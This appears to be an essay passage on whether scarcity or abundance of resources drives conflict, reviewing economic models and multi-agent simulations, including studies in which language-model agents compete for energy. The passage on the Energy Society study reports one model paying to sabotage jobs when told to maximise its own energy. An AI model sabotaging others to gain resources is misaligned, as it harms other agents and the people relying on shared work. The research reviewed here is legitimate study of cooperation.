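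Which of these matters more depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is *ε* and the quantity on sale is *q*, the total value of sales is proportional to

*q*<sup>1 − 1/*ε*</sup>.

When *ε* is below 1, people keep buying almost as much at higher prices, so scarcity raises the total value of the remaining resource. The incentive to attack then grows as the resource runs down, and war may become inevitable. When *ε* is above 1, buyers readily switch to something else, so scarcity reduces the total value of what an attacker could seize.

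A simplified version of the same formula, using a single year's sales, shows the effects of different kinds of growth. Each figure is the value of sales as a multiple of its starting level.

| Elasticity of demand | Supply halves | Supply doubles | Buyers want twice as much at every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, discovering more of a resource makes the whole supply less valuable and so less tempting to seize. But if the economies that use the resource double in size while supply stays fixed, the prize for seizing it quadruples. Similarly, Asian demand raised the price of African minerals. The cost of a war might double as the economies double, but the prize would still double relative to that cost. If supply and demand double together, the price doesn't change and the prize doubles, whatever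 the elasticity.

In the model, competition between companies can make war more likely. Each company extracts as much as is profitable at the current price and ignores its own small effect on the risk of invasion. When demand is inelastic, the companies deplete the resource too fast, and the period when invasion is likely comes sooner. A government that controlled extraction could slow it and sometimes prevent the war.

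But government control can also cause a war that competition would have avoided. When a single government sets the terms, a buyer has to keep spending on arms because being well armed gets it a better deal. It may decide that one war would cost less than arming forever, as in Powell's account of the cost of deterrence. Sellers may also restrict supply for reasons that have little to do with the resource. The United States cut off oil to Japan in the summer of 1941, largely because of Japan's expansion in China and Indochina. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December while its forces moved to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

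## What simulated agents and animals do when resources are scarce or plentiful

Researchers can repeat the same contest between simulated agents many times and change only the supply of resources. They can't do this with historical conflicts, for example to test whether Japan would still have attacked Pearl Harbor if it had had more oil.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a simple video game called Gathering. Two players share a patch of apples. Each apple a player picks earns one point, and another grows in its place after a fixed delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hitting the rival earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The players are small neural networks that begin by acting at random and learn by trial and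 error to score more.

After 40 million steps of training, players fired often where apples grew back slowly and less often where they grew back quickly. They also fired more when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were extremely plentiful, even the most patient players didn't learn to attack, because the apples grew back faster than one player could pick them.

Leibo and colleagues then paired players that had learned to be peaceful with players that had learned to be aggressive. When individual and common interests conflicted, the game was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player scored more by attacking whatever the other did, but two peaceful players scored more than two aggressive ones. Part of the reason to attack was greed, since a player could take everything once its rival was gone. The other part was fear, since a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never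 got time alone with the apples, while two aggressive players tended to remove each other in turn, so each got some.

### Why fighting can peak in the middle

A simplified orchard shows why abundant resources can end the fighting. Suppose a player can pick at most 20 apples in 100 steps, and a successful attack removes the rival for 100 steps. If *R* apples grow in that time, a player gets *R*/2 when sharing the orchard and *R* when alone, up to 20 in both cases.

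| Apples that grow in 100 steps | Harvest when sharing | Harvest alone | Gain from removing the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The gain is largest when the orchard grows just enough to keep one player busy, and it disappears when there is enough for two.

Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on what the attacker gives up. In Gathering, an attacker loses only the time it could have spent picking apples. If aiming makes it lose a fifth of the harvest it would get by sharing, attacking is worthwhile in any orchard that grows fewer than about 33 apples. When there are few apples to pick, an attacker gives up little by aiming, so scarcity doesn't discourage attacks.

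An animal that chases off a rival burns energy and risks injury, even when food is scarce. If an attack always loses the animal the equivalent of 4 apples, attacking is worthwhile only when the orchard grows between 8 and 32. Defending food isn't worthwhile when it is very scarce, or necessary when it is very plentiful. This is an example of what ecologists call economic defendability, the idea that an animal should defend a resource only when it gains more from exclusive use than it loses through defence. Dyson-Hudson and Smith applied the idea to human territories in 1978, and Grant applied it to animal aggression in 1993.

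If fighting follows this hump-shaped pattern, growth can increase or reduce it, depending on how plentiful resources were to begin with. Growth from 4 apples to 20 makes attacks more attractive, and growth from 20 to 40 makes them pointless. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about abundance because one covered a poorer place than the other.

The players in Gathering have linear values, since the thousandth apple earns as many points as the first. Abundance still made them peaceful, because a player can pick only so fast. An agent that could use its apples to build more pickers would escape this limit, and once it had built enough pickers to make apples scarce again, it would gain from removing its rival.

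Greater ability made players more aggressive in one game and more cooperative in another, because it helped them learn whichever tactic was harder. Players with larger neural networks attacked more in Gathering, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In the second game, two wolves hunt a single prey and earn more if they are together when they catch it. Players with larger networks cooperated more in this game, because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

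### When fighting keeps the supply up

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses a game in which players can damage the orchard by picking too much, unlike in Gathering. An apple grows back faster when there are more apples nearby, and if players strip an area completely, nothing grows there until the game restarts. The beam removes a rival for 25 steps in a game of roughly a thousand.

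In the first of three phases, which lasted about 900 games, the players were clumsy, rarely used the beam and left plenty of apples unpicked. They then became so good at picking that they had cleared the map of apples by halfway through each game. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

Players began attacking each other after about 1,500 games. At first, they attacked when hardly any apples were left, to stop a rival from taking the last ones. As they kept learning, they increasingly attacked even when more apples were left. One plausible reason is that a rival who picks an apple also slows the growth of other apples nearby, so players have future apples to protect even when the supply is good.

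Over the same period, the harvest recovered and slightly passed its original level. The beam removed players, which left fewer picking and gave the apples time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the players used the orchard much less sustainably. Fighting was therefore a cause of the abundance, so the fact that both increased in the third phase doesn't show that abundance causes fighting. Comparisons between countries at war and at peace can mislead for the same reason.

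In another version, only one of twelve players had a beam. It learned to guard a small territory, keep the others out and harvest the apples there without exhausting them. It collected more apples than the others, although it used less of the map. When walls or clusters of apples made an area easier to guard, the harvest became more unequal. Whether extra apples lead to fighting may therefore depend on where they grow as well as how many there are, much as oil on land seems to attract more fighting than oil at sea.

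### When scarcity protects the peaceful

Requejo and Camacho (2013), in *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents*, reached the opposite conclusion with a mathematical model. Their agents can't learn or recognise each other, and each holds either one unit of food or none. "Defectors" who hold a unit attack others at random to steal their food, but risk losing their own unit each time. "Cooperators" never steal, but they don't help each other either. All agents receive food from the environment at the same rate, and an agent that holds one unit and receives another splits into two copies. Deaths keep the total population constant.

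Let *α* be the number of attacks an armed thief makes per day, *γ* the food each agent receives per day, and *q* the chance that an attack costs the thief its unit. The peaceful type survives when

*α*/*γ* > *β<sub>c</sub>*, where *β<sub>c</sub>* ≈ 1/*q*³.

If *q* is one half, the approximation gives a threshold of 8, and the exact value is 7.58. If a thief attacks ten times a day, the peaceful type then dies out when each agent receives more than about 1.3 units of food a day, but survives alongside the thieves when each receives less.

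This happens because a thief needs a unit of food to attack. When food is scarce, most thieves have none at any given moment. They also steal from each other, which leaves many of them unable to attack.

Below the threshold, the equations imply that total attacks are proportional to the food supply. Cutting the supply from 1 unit a day to 0.5 halves the attacks and makes the peaceful share of the population about 2.6 times as large. This matches the contest models, in which a smaller prize leads to less waste.

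The result depends on keeping the population constant. In the same researchers' earlier models, food set the size of the population, so cutting the supply reduced the number of agents proportionally and left the mix of thieves and peaceful agents unchanged. The effect therefore comes from a change in food per agent rather than in total food. If a population can grow, it may also make plentiful resources scarce again. In the simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), an agent that moves uses 2 units of energy per step, and an agent with 150 units can reproduce, which adds another agent that needs energy.

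Requejo and Camacho cite laboratory experiments in which cooperative strains of yeast and of the bacterium *E. coli* survived when sugar was scarce, which fits their model. But these cells inherit their behavior rather than choose it, so the experiments show which types survive and provide little evidence about how a person or a state would respond to getting richer.

### Sharing and taking turns

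In Gathering, more patient players attacked more, because removing a rival takes time now but brings extra apples later. Patience has the opposite effect if a player needs its partner. *Generosity, selfishness and exploitation as optimal greedy strategies for resource sharing* (2019) models two players who repeatedly gather food and divide it. If the player who divides the food keeps too much, the other is too exhausted to gather anything next time. The player dividing the food can therefore get more in the long run by splitting it equally, even if it cares nothing about its partner.

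Players can also avoid fighting over something they can't split by taking turns with it. But a player who always grabs it gets everything from one who waits for a turn, so turn-taking needs some way to keep players from gaining by grabbing.

*Down with the Old orthogonality thesis, up with the New* announces a study, *The Prices of Autonomy in Resource Division*, in which taking turns beat hoarding in a series of tournaments. The tournaments followed the political scientist Robert Axelrod's contests between computer programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. According to the announcement, the winning strategy was too complicated to use without a computer. The author presents the result as a refutation of Bostrom's claim that hoarding is a useful means to many ends, and has published the software so that critics can enter their own strategies.

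The announcement gives no scores, and success in a tournament depends on who else enters. A strategy that punishes hoarders will do well against hoarders it can punish, but a contest between equals can't show what a far stronger agent would do. The tournaments were also about dividing scarce resources, so they don't show whether hoarding would do better or worse if resources were plentiful.

People often arrive at simpler forms of turn-taking without a computer. *Concord and contention in a dynamic bargaining experiment with costly conflict* (Xue, Sitzia and Turocy, 2022) reports an experiment in which pairs of people claimed assets in real time. Players earned income from the assets they controlled and lost money in proportion to how far their claims overlapped. Most pairs had small disputes while they worked out who would get what, sometimes by taking turns, but a sizeable minority lost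 a great deal. Because the pairs faced the same kind of problem, the size of the prize can't be the whole explanation for these differences.

### Language models competing for a shared resource

More recent experiments use language models as the players. In Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that can serve only some of them, such as a hospital's wireless channel. The agents run on small, old models with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each agent sees how many tried to use the resource in recent rounds, and its model predicts the next number. Agents that try to use the resource win the round if it can serve all of them; otherwise, it overloads and those that held back win.

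Johnson varied the resource's capacity from one agent to six and ran each main experiment 20 times for 500 rounds. He compared a sophisticated group, whose agents used different models and adjusted their behaviour over time, with a simple group, whose agents decided at random. The sophisticated group almost never overloaded the resource when it could serve more than about 60 per cent of the agents, but the simple group did better when it could serve fewer than about half.

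The simple group had an advantage because its designer set each agent's chance of trying to use the resource equal to the share of agents it could serve. With room for two out of seven, for example, each agent tries with probability 2/7. This rule overloads the resource about 32 per cent of the time with room for two and about 36 per cent with room for five, so the reversal comes mainly from changes in the sophisticated group.

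Johnson also let agents form factions with others who behaved similarly. The agents usually split into two groups of three and one loner. In a larger test with 15 agents, factions reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when the resource could serve 40 per cent of the agents and increased it by 8.9 points when the resource could serve 67 per cent. A faction limits how many agents act together, which helps when a large herd would cause an overload. But when there is more room, it keeps agents from spreading out to use the full capacity.

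When the resource had room for only one agent, the version with factions overloaded it 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the simple rule. Yet the agents that tended to follow their model's forecast won 84.2 per cent of rounds. Johnson describes this as individual success amid collective failure. An agent could win by using the resource only in the 8.5 per cent of rounds when it didn't overload, so most of those wins must have come from holding back while others overloaded it. The high win rate is therefore not evidence that a few agents captured the scarce resource.

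The agents in this game cannot attack each other, and they all score points in the same way. Diversity in how they predict and react makes scarcity worse, but this is different from diversity in what they want.

### Changing the goal as well as the supply

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli et al., 2026) came closer to varying both resources and values. Five agents, each running on a different language model with between 4 and 9 billion parameters, spend energy whenever they generate text and earn it by answering exam questions, called jobs. Larger models use more energy for each piece of text. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some. In one condition, agents are instructed to maximise their own energy, and in the other, the group's total.

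The researchers ran each condition five times with 12 jobs per round and five times with 6, for up to 30 rounds per run. They also tried a version with 12 jobs in which larger models used no extra energy, so the whole group had plenty. The table gives the average number of clashes per run. A clash occurred when several agents chose the same job, and they split the reward if more than one succeeded.

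| Supply | Clashes with own-energy goal | Clashes with group goal | Did agents donate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 jobs | 17.2 | 10.0 | Only with the group goal |
| 12 jobs | 12.8 | 8.6 | Only with the group goal |
| 12 jobs and cheap thinking for large models | 19.2 | 20.0 | No |

Halving the jobs led to more clashes, but the difference is not much larger than the usual variation between runs. The effect of halving the jobs on survival was mixed. With the own-energy goal, the three smaller models stayed active in every round at both supply levels. With the group goal, two of them became more efficient when there were fewer jobs. The energy earned for each unit spent rose from 0.91 to 1.27 units for one model and from 0.86 to 1.28 for the other. A shorter list may have made good jobs easier to spot, though Hansen and colleagues treat this explanation cautiously. The two largest models ran out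 of energy at least once in every run with either goal.

The goal agents were given changed their behaviour more clearly than the number of jobs did. Agents told to help the group donated energy to reactivate others, sometimes until they themselves shut down. Agents told to help themselves never donated in these versions.

But this difference disappeared when energy was plentiful. No agents shut down, so none needed rescuing, and agents with the group goal clashed as often as the others. Some of the extra clashes occurred because all five agents stayed active throughout. Abundance hid the difference between selfish and generous agents, whereas Forethought expects the reverse when people become rich. The agents could only accumulate their surplus. They had no shrines to build or woods to plant, so they could not differ over how to spend it.

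In another version, agents could spend 10 units of energy to sabotage a job, so that anyone who attempted it would earn nothing. Only one model did this, four times in all, and only when its goal was to maximise its own energy. The researchers tested sabotage only with 12 jobs, so we don't know whether it would have been more common with 6.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulated societies with different proportions of altruistic and selfish language-model agents, in harsh and rich environments, and measured how long each society survived. In the harsh environment, the effect of having more altruists differed between larger and smaller models. The design varies both motives and resources, but survival time is a poor measure of conflict because a society can die out through careless harvesting without any fighting.

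Experiments with language models may also exaggerate how much trouble scarcity would cause among people, because the models seem to manage shared resources worse than people do. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), most groups of language-model agents in an earlier test called GovSim failed to preserve a renewable resource. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared language models with people in a game about harvesting apples. The language models stripped the orchard in fewer than 250 steps, while the people usually finished with apples left. People also managed well under almost every disruption in a version that lasted 1,000 steps and in which apples grew back more slowly.

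Research on people is also mixed. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), another study of language-model agents, cites psychology studies in which scarcity often led to selfish or unethical behaviour, while abundance sometimes encouraged cooperation and sometimes greed.

Even selfish and altruistic agents disagree only about who should get the apples or the energy, while the Pilgrims and the Foresters also disagree about what the valley should look like. None of the experiments described here tests their situation. To do so, researchers would need to give two groups of agents the same basic needs and opposing plans for one shared space, then vary the supply from too little for survival to far more than anyone needs. They would also need to record both what each group asked for and how often it attacked, since the two can change in opposite directions.
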